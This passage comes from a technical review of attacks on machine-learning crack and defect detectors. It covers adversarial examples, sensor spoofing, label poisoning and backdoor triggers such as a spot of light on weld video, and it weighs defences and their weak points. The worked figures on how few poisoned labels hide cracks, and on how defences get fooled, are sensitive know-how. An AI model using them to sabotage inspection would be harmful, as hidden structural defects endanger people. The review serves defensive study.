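Rewarding agreement raised the consistency score, but not to its normal level. With nearly all the weight on agreement, the AUC was still 95%. But the scores in the table match those of two models with different backbones, so they don't show how well the recommended similar pairs would resist this attack.

Hiding a crack is easier than this attacker's task. A street scene contains many objects, and the attacker had to make two models invent or lose them in the same way. To hide a crack, an attacker only needs both models to return nothing for the cracked tile. The score is then 0 divided by 0, and the system has to treat two blank outputs as normal because sound concrete also produces them. Chen and colleagues didn't report an attack that aimed for blank outputs.

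Cracks would also cause false alarms. A box detector may split one long crack into several boxes, as YOLOv11 did on the rock cores, and each box may overlap too little with the full mask to count as a match. When an image has only one or two cracks, a single mismatch can lower the score from 1 to 0.

Small perturbations were harder to detect but did less harm. The Faster R-CNN detector's mAP fell from 30.2% to 25.4% at a perturbation size of 2/255 and to 4.2% at 8/255. In a separate test, the researchers drove towards a printed stop sign designed to fool only the box model. The sign fooled that model from 25 and 20 metres away, but the mask model still detected it and the system logged the conflict.

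### Comparing one sensor with another

Checking one model against another still relies on a single photograph. In *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness*, Walter, Barrett and Tam (2025) compared data from a camera, radar and AIS (the radio signals in which ships report their identity and position) on an uncrewed boat off Plymouth. They used a separate YOLOv8 model to detect vessels in each source.

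The system then makes three checks. It asks whether other sensors report the same vessel, whether the positions agree, and whether details such as the ship's length in the AIS message fit the size of the radar echo. Each check raises or lowers the model's confidence by a fixed amount δ, and the result stays between 0 and 1:

final confidence = first confidence ± δ₁ ± δ₂ ± δ₃

If each δ is 0.3, the confidence for a ship reported at 0.75 falls to 0 if the ship fails all three checks and rises to 1 if it passes all three. A buoy that broadcasts a tanker's AIS signal may pass the position check, but its radar echo is too small for a tanker.

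The table shows the mean squared difference between the confidence and the right answer (1 for a real vessel, 0 for an invented one). Lower values are better.

| Situation | Models alone | With cross-checks | Another defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.17 | 0.12 | – |
| Pixel changes | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.20 (JPEG) |
| Patch in the camera image | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.20 (adversarial training) |
| One false AIS or radar signal | 0.51 | 0.00 | – |
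| Three false signals | 0.64 | 0.51 | – |
| Five false signals | 0.62 | 0.44 | – |

Cross-checks completely defeated the patch and the single false signal, because no other sensor confirmed them. With three false signals, most of the benefit disappeared. The error fell slightly between three and five false signals, which is consistent with Walter and colleagues' claim that more false signals give the system more information to work with, but it was far higher in both cases than with one.

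JPEG compression worked better than the cross-checks against pixel changes, although its results varied more from scene to scene. The cross-checks probably did worse partly because the system combines the camera picture, chart and radar display into a single image before the three models process it. The attack changed that image so that both the radar and AIS models detected vessels that weren't there. Someone who can edit the combined image can alter the data from every sensor, so sensors meant to check each other need separate routes to the software as well as separate hardware.

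All these attacks created false vessels rather than hiding real ones. Preventing someone from hiding a crack requires a different rule for using a second sensor. Walter and colleagues' system lowers its confidence in anything that only one sensor detects. An ultrasonic probe, which sends sound through the material and listens for echoes, might miss a hairline crack that the camera sees, and the same rule would then lower the system's confidence in a correct detection. To catch hidden cracks, each sensor must be able to raise an alarm by itself, so false alarms add up as they do when any one of several models can raise an alarm.

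To defeat such a system, an attacker has to alter the data from every sensor that would show the crack, or tamper with the step where the software combines the data. An attacker who fakes a crack also has to make its position and size agree across the sensors. Filler smeared over a crack may hide it from a camera but not from an ultrasonic probe. Walter and colleagues similarly assume that radar is very hard to fake. Their checks raised the processing time from 0.10 to 0.28 seconds.

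### Combining defences on process sensors

Pozdnyakov, Kovalenko and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, tested whether combining two defences works better than using one. They used the Tennessee Eastman Process, a simulated chemical plant with 52 sensor and control values and 28 kinds of fault. Three neural networks classified the plant's condition from 32 consecutive readings.

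The six attacks were random noise, FGSM, PGD, DeepFool, C&W, and FGSM computed on a substitute network trained on the real model's inputs and outputs. The five single defences were adversarial training; quantisation, which rounds each reading to one of a fixed set of values; an autoencoder that reconstructs the readings; a training penalty that makes the output less sensitive to small changes; and defensive distillation, which trains a second model on the first one's softened probabilities. The combined defence used adversarial training on FGSM examples and quantisation to 256 values.

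The table gives the results for one of the networks, a convolutional network for time series. At an ε of 0.30, an attack may change a reading by up to 0.30 of its standard deviation. The two columns headed "worst" show the lowest accuracy under any of the six attacks.

| Defence | No attack | Worst, ε = 0.03 | Worst, ε = 0.30 | PGD, ε = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 47% | 19% | 29% |
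| Adversarial training on PGD | 77% | 76% | 72% | 73% |
| Autoencoder | 77% | 74% | 53% | 66% |
| Quantisation to 32 values | 82% | 70% | 29% | 30% |
| Sensitivity penalty | not stated | 75% | 5% | 19% |
| Defensive distillation | not stated | 46% | 23% | 81% |
| FGSM training and quantisation to 256 values | 89% | 70% | 42% | 42% |

The combination kept almost all of the accuracy on normal data, while adversarial training alone lost 13 points. Adversarial training alone did better in the worst case under attack at both budgets. An owner who expects few attacks may still prefer the combination, though Pozdnyakov and colleagues acknowledge that it protects poorly against strong PGD.

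The comparison doesn't show what quantisation contributed, because the two defences also used different training attacks. Adversarial training alone used PGD at many values of ε, while the combination used FGSM at a single value, 0.1. FGSM training at that value, without quantisation, also kept 90% accuracy on normal data. The combination's good result on normal data and its weakness against PGD may therefore both come mostly from milder training. A fair test would use the same training attack with and without quantisation.

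Testing a defence against only one attack can mislead, as the results for defensive distillation show. Its accuracy was 81% under PGD, the highest of any defence in the table, but fell to 26% under the attack made on a substitute network, a sign that distillation had only masked the gradient.

Defences can also interfere with each other. Pozdnyakov and colleagues cite earlier research that found many protection methods incompatible in principle. Two defences that each stop 70% of attacks would together stop 91% if they failed independently. But as with the three models, an attacker who knows both defences will look for changes that get past both.

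## Corrupted training data and hidden triggers

A poisoning attack corrupts the photographs or labels used to train a crack detector, which can make it miss cracks. Comparing the outputs of three detectors won't reveal the attack if all three were trained on the same corrupted data. The attacker may not have to break in, because labels often come from outsiders. *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, by Jha, Hayase and Oh, gives the example of crowd-sourced labelling, which a malicious outsider could do.

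### Wrong labels, altered images and backdoors

*Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025) distinguishes attackers who want to make a model worse overall from those who want it to make a particular error on some inputs. The attacks also differ in what the attacker changes. The table shows how each attack would hide a crack.

| Attack | Training images | Labels | Trigger needed at inspection? |
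|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | unchanged | some cracked images relabelled "uncracked" | no |
| Altered images | subtly changed | correct | no |
| Backdoor with changed labels | trigger added to cracked images | changed to "uncracked" | yes |
| Backdoor with unchanged labels | trigger added to uncracked images | correct | yes |

Wrong labels do much more damage when they all point the same way. Suppose the attacker relabels a random share f of the cracked tiles as "uncracked". If tiles of a certain appearance are cracked with probability q, the training labels now call them cracked with probability

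(1 − f) × q

With f = 0.5, the probability of a "cracked" label can't exceed 0.5 even for an obvious crack, so a model that learns these probabilities never gives a crack a score above a threshold of 0.5. On the bridge decks of SDNET2018, the attacker would have to relabel 1,013 of the 2,025 cracked tiles, only 7.4% of all 13,620. Flipping 7.4% of the labels at random in both directions would do little harm if the model had plenty of data, because "cracked" would still be the more common label for the kinds of tile that usually show cracks.

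An attacker who wants the model to miss only hairline cracks needs fewer wrong labels. If 300 tiles show hairline cracks, relabelling 200 of them as crack-free changes 1.5% of the dataset and teaches the model that such a line is a crack only one time in three.

Testing the model may not reveal the problem. If the owner takes the test data from the same corrupted collection, the test labels contain the same errors and the model appears accurate. A reviewer who finds a few wrong labels may not suspect an attack either, since the expert review of Kamada and colleagues' results suggests that about 2% of SDNET2018's labels are wrong anyway.

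The label for a segmentation model is a mask, which an attacker can draw slightly too thin. If every training mask omits one pixel along each side of the crack, a model that learns this will measure cracks about 0.14 mm too narrow in photographs like those of Rostami and colleagues. A crack 1.74 mm wide, just wide enough to count as "Critical" in the earlier example, would measure 1.60 mm and count as "Medium".

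Altering images without changing their labels is harder to spot. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* describes attacks that make training images whose features, as the model computes them, match those of one chosen target. An attacker could subtly alter photographs of sound concrete until their features resemble those of a particular crack. The label "uncracked" is still correct, so a reviewer sees nothing wrong, but the model may learn to give that label to the crack.

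### How a model learns to ignore a crack

A backdoor works because the model learns that the trigger predicts the label. The process is easiest to follow in a model with only two inputs. Let c be 1 if a tile shows a crack and 0 if it doesn't, and let t be 1 if the tile contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. The score is

s = −3 + 6c + wt

where w is the weight of the trigger. At first w is 0, so a cracked tile scores +3 (a 95% probability of a crack) and a sound tile scores −3 (5%).

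The attacker now adds 20 poisoned tiles to 980 clean ones. Each of the 20 shows a crack and the trigger but carries the label "uncracked". The model classifies them as cracked with near certainty, so each has a loss of 3.05. Together they contribute 61 to the total loss, more than the 48 from all the clean tiles.

Training can reduce this loss by lowering w. It could also lower the weight on cracks, but that would cause errors on clean cracked tiles. Lowering w doesn't affect the scores of clean tiles, because t is 0 on all of them. Once w reaches −6, a cracked tile with the trigger scores −3, and the predicted probability of a crack is 5%.

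Tiles without the trigger still get exactly the same scores, so testing the model on 10,000 ordinary photographs would not reveal the trigger. In a real neural network, the same parameters process both the crack and the trigger, so learning the trigger can also change the scores of ordinary images, but accuracy on those images can stay almost the same.

The attack is harder when the labels are left unchanged. If the trigger appears only on correctly labelled sound tiles, the model already classifies them correctly, so training does little to make it rely on the trigger. Each poisoned tile's effect on w is proportional to the probability of a crack that the model gives it. This is 0.95 for a mislabelled cracked tile and 0.05 for a sound one, so a sound tile has about a twentieth of the effect. An attacker can compensate by using many more poisoned images or by making their ordinary features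 harder to recognise. A sound tile that scores 0 instead of −3 has about ten times the effect on w.

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) also treats a trigger as just another feature in the data. It measures a feature's strength as the average change in the model's output on images with that feature when one more training image contains it. A model can learn a strong feature from few examples, and the paper cites work showing that about 100 poisoned images can be enough, even in a dataset collected from the web. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) had reported attack success rates above 90% from a small number of poisoned examples, and showed that physical objects could act as triggers.

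Some datasets contain triggers that nobody planted. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to a photograph could make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", whatever else the picture showed. Crack datasets could have similar weaknesses. If nearly all the painted walls in a dataset are uncracked, a model may learn to treat paint as a sign of "no crack", and an attacker could exploit this by painting a cracked wall.

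### Cracks in laser welds

The most direct evidence on crack detectors comes from *An illumination based backdoor attack against crack detection systems* (2025). Huo, Schmies and colleagues studied solidification cracks, which form in a weld as the molten metal hardens. They laser-welded stainless steel sheets 1 mm thick, pulled on them to make some welds crack, and filmed the process at 778 frames a second. A small convolutional network then classified each frame as cracked or uncracked.

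Without an attack, the network's accuracy was 99.26%. Only about 200 of a video's nearly 4,000 frames show the crack, so a program that always output "no crack" would be right about 95% of the time.

The attacker in this experiment could change the training data but didn't know the network or control its training. The trigger was a spot of light, which looks less suspicious near a weld than a printed pattern would. Huo and colleagues simulated the light by brightening part of the image in software, in both training and testing.

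The attack with changed labels added the light to cracked frames and relabelled them "uncracked". The attack with unchanged labels added the light only to uncracked frames. It had little success until the contrast of those frames was also changed, which made their ordinary features harder to learn.

The table shows how the results depended on the amount of poisoned data. According to the paper, 10% of the cracked data was 2% of the whole training set, so about a fifth of the set must have been cracked frames. The third column uses that figure.

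| Labels | Frames poisoned | Share of the whole training set | Accuracy without the trigger | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | 5% of cracked frames | 1% | 99.07% | 58.29% |
| Changed | 10% of cracked frames | 2% | 98.83% | 98.86% |
| Unchanged | 10% of uncracked frames | 8% | 98.42% | 62.86% |
| Unchanged | 30% of uncracked frames | 24% | 98.78% | 75.43% |
| Unchanged | 50% of uncracked frames | 40% | 99.23% | 94.86% |
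| Unchanged | 70% of uncracked frames | 56% | 92.23% | 100% |

With changed labels, poisoning 2% of the data was enough. In separate tests that poisoned the same share but varied the lighting, the success rate was at most 94.29%. With unchanged labels, a similar result took about 40% of the data. Few outsiders could corrupt that much, but a company that supplies the whole dataset could. Poisoning 56% made the attack succeed every time but reduced ordinary accuracy to 92.23%, which should alert any owner who tests the model.

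These success rates are measured per frame, and a crack appears in many frames. In the example video, both poisoned models still detected the crack when the light was present, but later than without it. With changed labels, the light delayed the alarm by 122 frames (0.16 seconds), from frame 1532 to frame 1654. With unchanged labels, it delayed the alarm by 132 frames (0.17 seconds), from frame 1521 to frame 1653. The laser travelled at one metre per minute, so it welded another 2.6 to 2.8 mm during the delay.

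Such a delay matters if the system has to stop or adjust the laser as soon as a crack forms. If it only sorts finished welds into good and bad, a single alarm may be enough, and this weld would still have failed inspection. A success rate of 94.29% therefore doesn't mean that 94% of cracks go unreported.

The experiment was also small. The training set contained 12 videos, ten with cracks and two without. Nearly all the published success rates are consistent with a test on 175 cracked frames, about as many as one video contains. Neighbouring frames look almost the same, so such a test is much weaker evidence than one on 175 separate cracks.

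Huo and colleagues don't report how an unpoisoned model performs under the same light. A bright spot can hide part of a crack, so the light may have caused some of the misses without the backdoor. The light alone is unlikely to explain all of them, because the attack's success rate rose from 58% to 99% when the share of poisoned data doubled. With the light in some positions, the model trained with changed labels missed fewer than half of the cracked frames.

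A real lamp's light would reflect off molten metal and might change the camera's exposure, but the simulation includes neither effect. Because the trigger is common, stray light from a nearby lamp could also activate the backdoor by accident.

### Defects on steel surfaces

Altered images had much less effect in a test on steel. *Poisoning Object Detection Models for Surface Defect Inspection in Steel Manufacturing* (2026), by researchers in Norway and Finland, used a popular object detector and a collection of images from the steel industry. The researchers poisoned either the labels or the images to make the detector misjudge how critical a defect was, get its size wrong, or miss it.

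Wrong labels caused serious errors in defect size and criticality with less than 12% of the training data compromised. The paper's abstract doesn't list missed defects among these errors, so the result may not apply equally to hiding a crack. The size errors make sense because an object detector learns how large a defect is from the rectangles in its training data. If someone has shrunk those rectangles, it will learn to draw smaller ones.

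Altering the images had little effect on inspection accuracy, even when the researchers poisoned more than half of the examples in a class. This percentage isn't directly comparable with the one for the label attack because the two have different bases. In a dataset with ten equally common classes, for example, half of one class is 5% of the data. Part of the difference in effect between the two attacks could therefore come from the number of examples poisoned.

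### Why altered images worked on welds but not on steel

The two experiments may disagree less than they seem to, because they measured different things. Huo and colleagues altered 40% of their training data without changing any labels, and the model still classified 99.23% of ordinary frames correctly. By that measure, their attack also had little effect. The attack became apparent only when they added the trigger to the test images.

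The abstract of *Poisoning Object Detection Models for Surface Defect Inspection in Steel Manufacturing* reports the effect on inspection accuracy but doesn't mention a trigger. If the test images were ordinary, the experiment shows that altered training images didn't make the detector worse in general, but the detector could still have had a backdoor.

The attackers' goals also differed. On the welds, the model only had to learn to associate light with "no crack". Making a detector underestimate a defect's size is harder, because the rectangles labelling the poisoned images are still correct and don't give it a wrong size to learn.

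The type of model probably matters too. Huo and colleagues' network gives one answer for the whole frame, so a bright spot can affect that answer even if it doesn't touch the crack. An object detector makes separate predictions for many parts of an image, and several studies have found it hard to plant a backdoor in one. *BadDet+* (2026) reports that poisoned data alone is not enough for a robust attack, even with a much larger share of poisoned images. Its own method adds a penalty during training, so the attacker must control the training process. *AutoDetect* (2025), a study of military-vehicle detectors, found that patch-based poisoning worked only when a substantial part of the data was poisoned.

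But *Untargeted Backdoor Attack against Object Detection* (2022) describes a counterexample, an attack that uses only poisoned data and makes a detector miss objects marked with the trigger in both digital and physical tests. *BadDet+* argues that earlier evaluations of such attacks had blind spots, so this attack's success may depend on how the researchers tested it. A buyer still shouldn't assume that an object detector is safe from backdoors.

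Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison, which would mean training both kinds of model on the same crack images, with the same share poisoned, and testing each model with and without the trigger.

### An object placed on a metal plate

Tests with light added by software can't show whether a physical trigger would work. CEA-List's *SHM*, a 2026 article from the French research institute, describes an experiment on a real metal plate. Sensors on the plate recorded guided waves, which are vibrations that travel along a structure and change when they meet a defect. A neural network used the recordings to estimate the defect's position and size. Because the data were sensor signals rather than photographs, the success rates can't be applied directly to a camera system.

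The researchers trained the network to underestimate defects whenever a certain object lay on the plate. CEA-List reports that the attack succeeded in more than 80% of physical trials, while the network behaved normally on ordinary data. With a digital trigger, the success rate was above 90%.

The attack had been much less reliable at first. *Deceiving Defect Detection*, the slides from a September 2025 workshop, reports a success rate of 51.8% for the physical trigger, compared with 85.7% to 98.2% for digital ones. These percentages correspond to 29, 48 and 55 out of 56, which suggests that the test had 56 measurements. With a sample that small, the physical trigger's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 65%.

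A digital trigger changes only the pixels where the attacker puts it, whereas a real object also disturbs the waves, and therefore the signal from the defect. The attack failed when the object and the defect blocked each other, but according to the slides, it could often succeed if the attacker knew where to place the object. CEA-List's later article doesn't explain what raised the rate from about half to more than 80%. The full paper was still to come, so these figures are preliminary.

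The definition of success also makes the early results hard to interpret. An attack counted as successful if the network estimated a radius below 1 mm, the threshold below which the owner wouldn't need to act. But even the unpoisoned network's radius estimates were off by an average of 1.51 mm. If some of the test defects were small, it might have estimated a few of them to be below 1 mm without any attack.

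The attacker also had more control over training than the one in the weld experiment. The object made it harder for the network to learn where defects were, so the researchers changed the training procedure to ignore position errors on the poisoned examples. A company that trains the model for the owner can do this, but someone who only supplies images or labels can't.

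## Defences against poisoned data and backdoors

A poisoning attack is easiest to stop before training, when a wrong label can still be corrected in the data file. After training, the owner has to find a backdoor without knowing the trigger and remove it without damaging the rest of the model. Most research deals with this harder task. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that nearly 60% of the defences work on finished models, while fewer than 5% work only before training. Nobody seems to have tested any of these defences on crack images.

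### Recording where the data came from

A provenance record lists who took each photograph, who labelled it and who changed it later. It can include a cryptographic hash, which is a short code computed from the image file. If anyone edits the file after the owner records the hash, the new hash won't match the recorded one. This check doesn't detect images that a supplier poisoned before delivery, because the recorded hashes were computed from the poisoned files.

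The record also lets an owner check one source against the others. In the main tests of the weld experiment, all the poisoned frames came from one of 12 videos. An owner could train a model on the other 11 and compare its predictions on the twelfth with that video's labels. Someone should look at any frames labelled "uncracked" in which the model detects cracks. This would probably expose the attack that changed labels, but not the one that left the correct labels in place.

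Downloaded models need a record as well. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a backdoor in a public image model can survive fine-tuning and pass to models built from it. Checking the crack photographs won't reveal it, because the poison was in someone else's data. A hash that matches the publisher's shows that nobody swapped the file on the way, but the file may already have contained a backdoor if the publisher was careless or dishonest.

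### What the SDNET2018 audit shows about labels

Accidental labelling errors can hide a deliberate attack. The model built by Kamada and colleagues disagreed with the labels on 214 of the 6,273 test tiles from SDNET2018. Experts who reviewed the results blamed the labels for about half of those disagreements, or 1.7% of the test tiles. In the weld experiment, mislabelling 2% of the training frames was enough to plant a backdoor. An attack of that size on SDNET2018 would only roughly double the number of wrong labels.

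The honest errors may also look like the attacker's. In 179 of the 214 disagreements, the label was "uncracked" and the model predicted a crack, as would happen if an attacker had deliberately hidden a crack. Many of these tiles showed small cracks or an uneven surface, so an honest labeller could easily have mislabelled them. A wide, obvious crack labelled "uncracked" is more suspicious, so auditors should record how visible each missed crack is.

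Some of the disagreements may not be errors. The labels came from Utah, but the experts used a Japanese standard, under which the crack width that requires repair ranges from 0.2 to 1.0 mm depending on conditions. Without a written rule for what counts as a crack, an auditor can't tell a wrong label from one that follows a different convention.

The audit could also miss poisoned labels, because the experts checked only tiles on which the model and the label disagreed. A model trained on poisoned labels learns to reproduce them, so the experts would never see those tiles. Kamada and colleagues' own fine-tuning illustrates the problem. It adjusted the network to match the labels, right or wrong, and raised accuracy on bridge decks from 96.5% to 99.7%. If half of the 71 disagreements on bridge decks were labelling errors, a perfect detector would score only about 98% against these labels, so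 the fine-tuned model must have learned to repeat some of the errors.

A better audit has a second person label a random sample without seeing the first labels. At the rate of unintentional errors given above, 1,000 tiles would contain about 17 wrong labels, give or take 4. Poisoning another 2% would add about 20, which the owner would notice only if they knew the normal error rate. If time is short, the auditors should first look for cracks that were left unlabelled. *How Do Label Errors Affect Thin Crack Detection by DNNs* (2023) simulated labelling errors and found that leaving out cracks harmed a model more than marking cracks that weren't there.

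Software can help choose which labels to check. Deep k-NN, a method that Abbasi and colleagues describe, compares each image's label with those of the images whose features are most similar. If a tile is labelled "uncracked" but nine of its ten nearest neighbours are labelled "cracked", its label is probably wrong. The method fails when the attacker controls most of the neighbours. In the earlier example, where the attacker relabelled 200 of 300 hairline cracks, the software would tend to flag the 100 correct labels.

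### Finding poisoned images through the trained model

A trained network may represent poisoned images differently from clean ones even when people can't see the difference. The spectral signatures method uses this. For each label, the software collects the features h of every training image, subtracts their average μ and finds the direction v along which they vary most. Each image then gets a score:

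score = (v · (h − μ))²

The owner removes the images with the highest scores and retrains the model.

Suppose 1,000 tiles are labelled "uncracked", 20 of them are poisoned, and the trigger shifts their features by 10 units in one direction. The average shift is 0.2. Each tile's score is its squared distance from that average, so a clean tile scores 0.04 and a poisoned one about 96. But the software measures distance along the direction with the most variance, and the trigger's direction has a variance of only 0.02 × 0.98 × 10² = 1.96. If the difference between wet and dry concrete causes a variance of 4 in another direction, the software picks that direction and removes unusually wet or dry tiles instead. A later method, SPECTRE, first estimates how much clean images vary and rescales the features to even out that variation, which makes a weak trigger easier to find.

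Activation clustering uses k-means to divide the images with each label into two groups, and flags a small, tight group as suspicious. Cracked tiles relabelled "uncracked" may form such a group because the network classifies them by the trigger rather than by the absence of a crack. But the smaller group may also be harmless tiles, such as those that show joints.

Both methods need the training images. An owner who buys a finished model usually doesn't have them.

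### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse needs only the model and some clean images. For each label, it searches for a single pattern p and mask m that produce that label when the software pastes them onto any image x:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · p

The mask has a value between 0 and 1 at each pixel, and the search minimises

average loss for the chosen label + λ × (sum of all mask values)

The second term favours small masks. If one label needs a much smaller mask than the others, the model probably has a backdoor for that label. Abbasi and colleagues say this approach can fail when the trigger is large, spread over the image or different for each image.

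The usual test also fails on a crack classifier with two labels, because it can never flag either mask. The test measures how far each mask's size is from the median, divides this by 1.4826 times the median of those distances, and counts a score above 2 as suspicious. With two labels, both masks are equally far from the median, so both always score 1 / 1.4826 = 0.67, however small one of them is.

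An owner could instead compare each mask with the mask for the same label in a model trained on trusted data. Comparing the two labels' masks with each other would be misleading, because even in a clean crack detector a thin dark line acts as a small "trigger" for "cracked". The mask for "uncracked" probably has to be larger, since it must hide cracks in many different places.

### Removing a backdoor

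Fine-pruning is meant to remove a backdoor without reconstructing the trigger. The owner runs clean images through the network and deletes the neurons that hardly respond, since these may be the ones that respond to the trigger. The owner then briefly retrains the remaining neurons on clean images. An attacker who controls training can defeat this by making the same neurons respond to both cracks and the trigger.

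Retraining on clean images may not be enough to remove a backdoor. In the two-input model from the previous section, the score was −3 + 6c + wt, and the backdoor was in the trigger's weight, w. On clean images t is 0, so retraining never changes w. In a real network, the trigger shares parameters with other features, so retraining may weaken the backdoor but won't necessarily remove it.

Huo and Wolter, two of the researchers behind the weld attack, have since proposed a repair method in *NT-ML* (2025). They observed that when a trigger fools a model, the model often still ranks the true class second. They therefore train a second model on the first model's probabilities, leaving out the class given by the label. The two models then learn from each other on a small set of clean images. Huo and Wolter report lower attack success rates than five other defences on small photographs and traffic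 signs. The six attacks they tested included one that used reflections as its trigger.

As written, the method wouldn't work on a detector that only distinguishes "cracked" from "uncracked". With one class left out, the other's rescaled probability is eᶻ / eᶻ = 1 for any score z, so the training loss is −1 × log 1 = 0 and the second model learns nothing. Dividing the images into more classes, such as hairline crack, wide crack, joint and plain concrete, might solve this, but nobody seems to have tried it.

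### How well these defences do in recent tests

Abad and colleagues also tested 15 defences in more than 3,000 experiments, using each defence's default settings. The table shows average results for three of them across several attacks and networks on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs of 100 kinds of object.

| Defence | What it does | Attack success rate, 1% poisoned | Accuracy, 1% poisoned | Accuracy, nothing poisoned |
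|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | removes outlying training images | 63.5% | 57.9% | 69.1% |
| NAD | retrains the model to imitate a copy fine-tuned on clean images | 33.2% | 64.5% | 68.3% |
| Meta-Sift | selects training images that are probably clean | 22.7% | 12.3% | 12.6% |

On these images, Meta-Sift stopped most attacks but made the model useless. On the much larger ImageNet collection, it kept accuracy at about 71% and reduced attack success to below 1%, while NAD badly damaged the model. A defence's results on one dataset therefore don't reliably predict its results on another, and crack images differ from both datasets. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that tuning the settings would probably have improved several of the defences, but an owner who doesn't know whether there is a backdoor has little to guide the tuning.

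In a separate test, Neural Cleanse and two similar methods detected backdoors with a simple visible patch but missed a successful attack called Narcissus, which leaves the labels unchanged.

### A guarantee from separate training sets

An owner who controls training can limit the damage from poisoned images without finding them, by dividing the training data into k separate parts, training one model on each and taking a majority vote of their predictions. The rule for assigning an image to a part must not depend on the other images, so that one poisoned image can affect only one model.

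If a models vote for the winning answer and b for the other, r poisoned images can at worst move r votes from one side to the other. The answer can't change as long as

r < (a − b) / 2

With 51 models and a vote of 41 to 10, the limit is 15.5. Fifteen poisoned images could narrow the vote to 26 to 25 without changing the answer. The guarantee holds for any trigger and any kind of change to the training data, but the guaranteed answer may still be wrong, as with randomised smoothing.

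The drawback is that each model is trained on very few cracks. Kamada and colleagues used 11,595 bridge-deck tiles from SDNET2018 for training, of which 1,171 were cracked. The table shows the effect that dividing these tiles among several models would have.

| Models | Cracked tiles per model | Most poisoned tiles that a unanimous vote can withstand |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | about 106 | 5 |
| 51 | about 23 | 25 |
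| 101 | about 12 | 50 |
| 465 | 2 or 3 | 232 |

The last row corresponds to poisoning 2% of the tiles, the share that was enough in the weld experiment. Two or three cracked tiles are too few to train a useful crack detector. Starting every model from the same public network would help, but if that network has a backdoor, all the models may inherit it and the guarantee no longer holds.

Good provenance records make the guarantee much easier to achieve, because the owner can divide the data by source. Ten of the 12 weld videos contained cracks, so five models could each train on two of them, and the other two videos could go to any of the five. Poisoning one video would then affect only one model, however many frames the attacker changed, and could not change the result of a 4-to-1 vote. The guarantee fails if one supplier secretly provides videos under several names.

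### Would they catch a trigger that looks like ordinary light?

Huo and colleagues tested no defences against their weld attack, and they only simulated the light. *LaserGuider* (2024) describes a similar attack on traffic signs that worked with real light. The researchers used software to add laser spots to 5% of the training images and changed the labels on those images. When they then shone laser pointers at real signs, the attack succeeded on 90.5% to 95.3% of the photographs, depending on the type of spot. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed close to the 96.8% of an unpoisoned model. Without a test on crack images, one can only infer from how the defences work whether they would catch such a trigger.

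On the welds, the attack with unchanged labels would be particularly hard to find, because half of the uncracked frames contained the light. In the spectral signatures example, if 500 of the 1,000 tiles are poisoned, the average shift is 5 and every tile, clean or poisoned, scores 25. Activation clustering might separate the two halves, but neither is small, and they would look like frames filmed under two kinds of lighting. Both methods would be more likely to detect the attack with changed labels, because it poisoned far fewer frames, unless ordinary glare varies enough to hide the trigger.

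The other defences have weaknesses here too. Neural Cleanse is designed to find small triggers, but a spot with a radius of 20 pixels covers about 15% of the 128 × 64 frame that the weld network receives. Fine-pruning may keep the neurons that respond to the light because ordinary reflections also activate them. Khaddaj and colleagues can prove that their method finds poisoned images, but their proof assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data, and in a crack dataset the strongest feature may well be the crack.

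A more promising approach is to test for this trigger directly. The owner can shine a lamp on known cracks, or add bright spots to their photographs in software, and measure how many the model misses. The owner should also run the test on a model trained on trusted data, because glare can hide a crack without any backdoor. If the suspect model misses many more cracks than the trusted one, the owner can retrain it on brightly lit cracks with correct labels. In the two-input model, this would work where clean images didn't, because t is now 1 and the correct label pushes w back up. But the owner has to guess the trigger, and the attacker could have used a paint mark or a strip of tape instead.

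## Nuclear inspection: exposure to attack and the safeguards around the model

A crack detector used on reactor parts has the weaknesses described so far, but its output isn't the only basis for judging whether a part is safe. Engineers review the detector's results, inspect the part again later and may test it by another method. To succeed, an attack has to cause an error that all of these checks miss. The difficulty depends largely on whether the checks use the same images and model as the detector.

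### Crack detectors for reactor parts

Radiation and heat keep people away from many reactor parts, so technicians inspect them on video, often filmed underwater. In 2017, Mohammad Jahanshahi's group at Purdue University presented two systems for finding cracks in this footage. The first, CRAQ, looked for changes in the texture of steel. R&D World's *System Automatically Detects Cracks in Nuclear Power Plants* (2017) describes tests on stainless steel specimens that had welds, scratches and grinding marks as well as cracks.

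The second system used a convolutional network, and Purdue University's *System uses ‘deep learning’ to detect cracks in nuclear reactors* (2017) explains how it worked. The network examined overlapping patches of each frame. The software then tracked each suspected crack from frame to frame and combined the results, a step called frame fusion. It used a naive Bayes rule, which treats each frame as separate evidence. In simplified form,

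odds of a crack = prior odds × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

where rᵢ is how many times more likely the network's result for frame i would be with a crack than without one. Suppose the prior odds are 1 to 100 and each of ten frames has an r of 2. The product is 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so the odds rise to about 10 to 1, a probability of 91%. If one frame is spoiled and its r drops to 0.5, the probability is still 72%.

Frame fusion therefore helps against a disturbance that affects only a few frames, such as a passing shadow, but not against one that affects them all. If something lowers every r to 0.8, the probability falls to about 0.1%, below the 0.8% that a single frame would give. The rule multiplies the same error ten times because it treats the frames as independent.

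The Purdue system found 98.3% of cracks, with 0.1 false positives per frame. At 30 frames a second, that is about 10,800 false positives per hour of video, although many may be the same mark in successive frames. The researchers used videos of 20 underwater specimens made to represent reactor components. *Remote Image Analysis for Crack Detection*, a Purdue Research Foundation page offering the technology for licence, describes them as "nuclear power plant inspection videos", which makes the test sound closer to real use than it was. The page rates the technology's readiness at 5 on a scale of 1 to 9, which usually means it has worked in a realistic setting but not yet in operation.

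A more recent project inspects CANDU reactors, a Canadian design, while they are being refurbished. Engineers film the insides of the calandria tubesheet bores, the holes through which tubes pass into the reactor vessel. According to *Automated Defect Detection in Calandria Tubesheet Bores for CANDU Reactors* (2024), they then search the footage by hand for defects that might make a later leak test fail. Radiation fills the video with visual noise, which slows the search.

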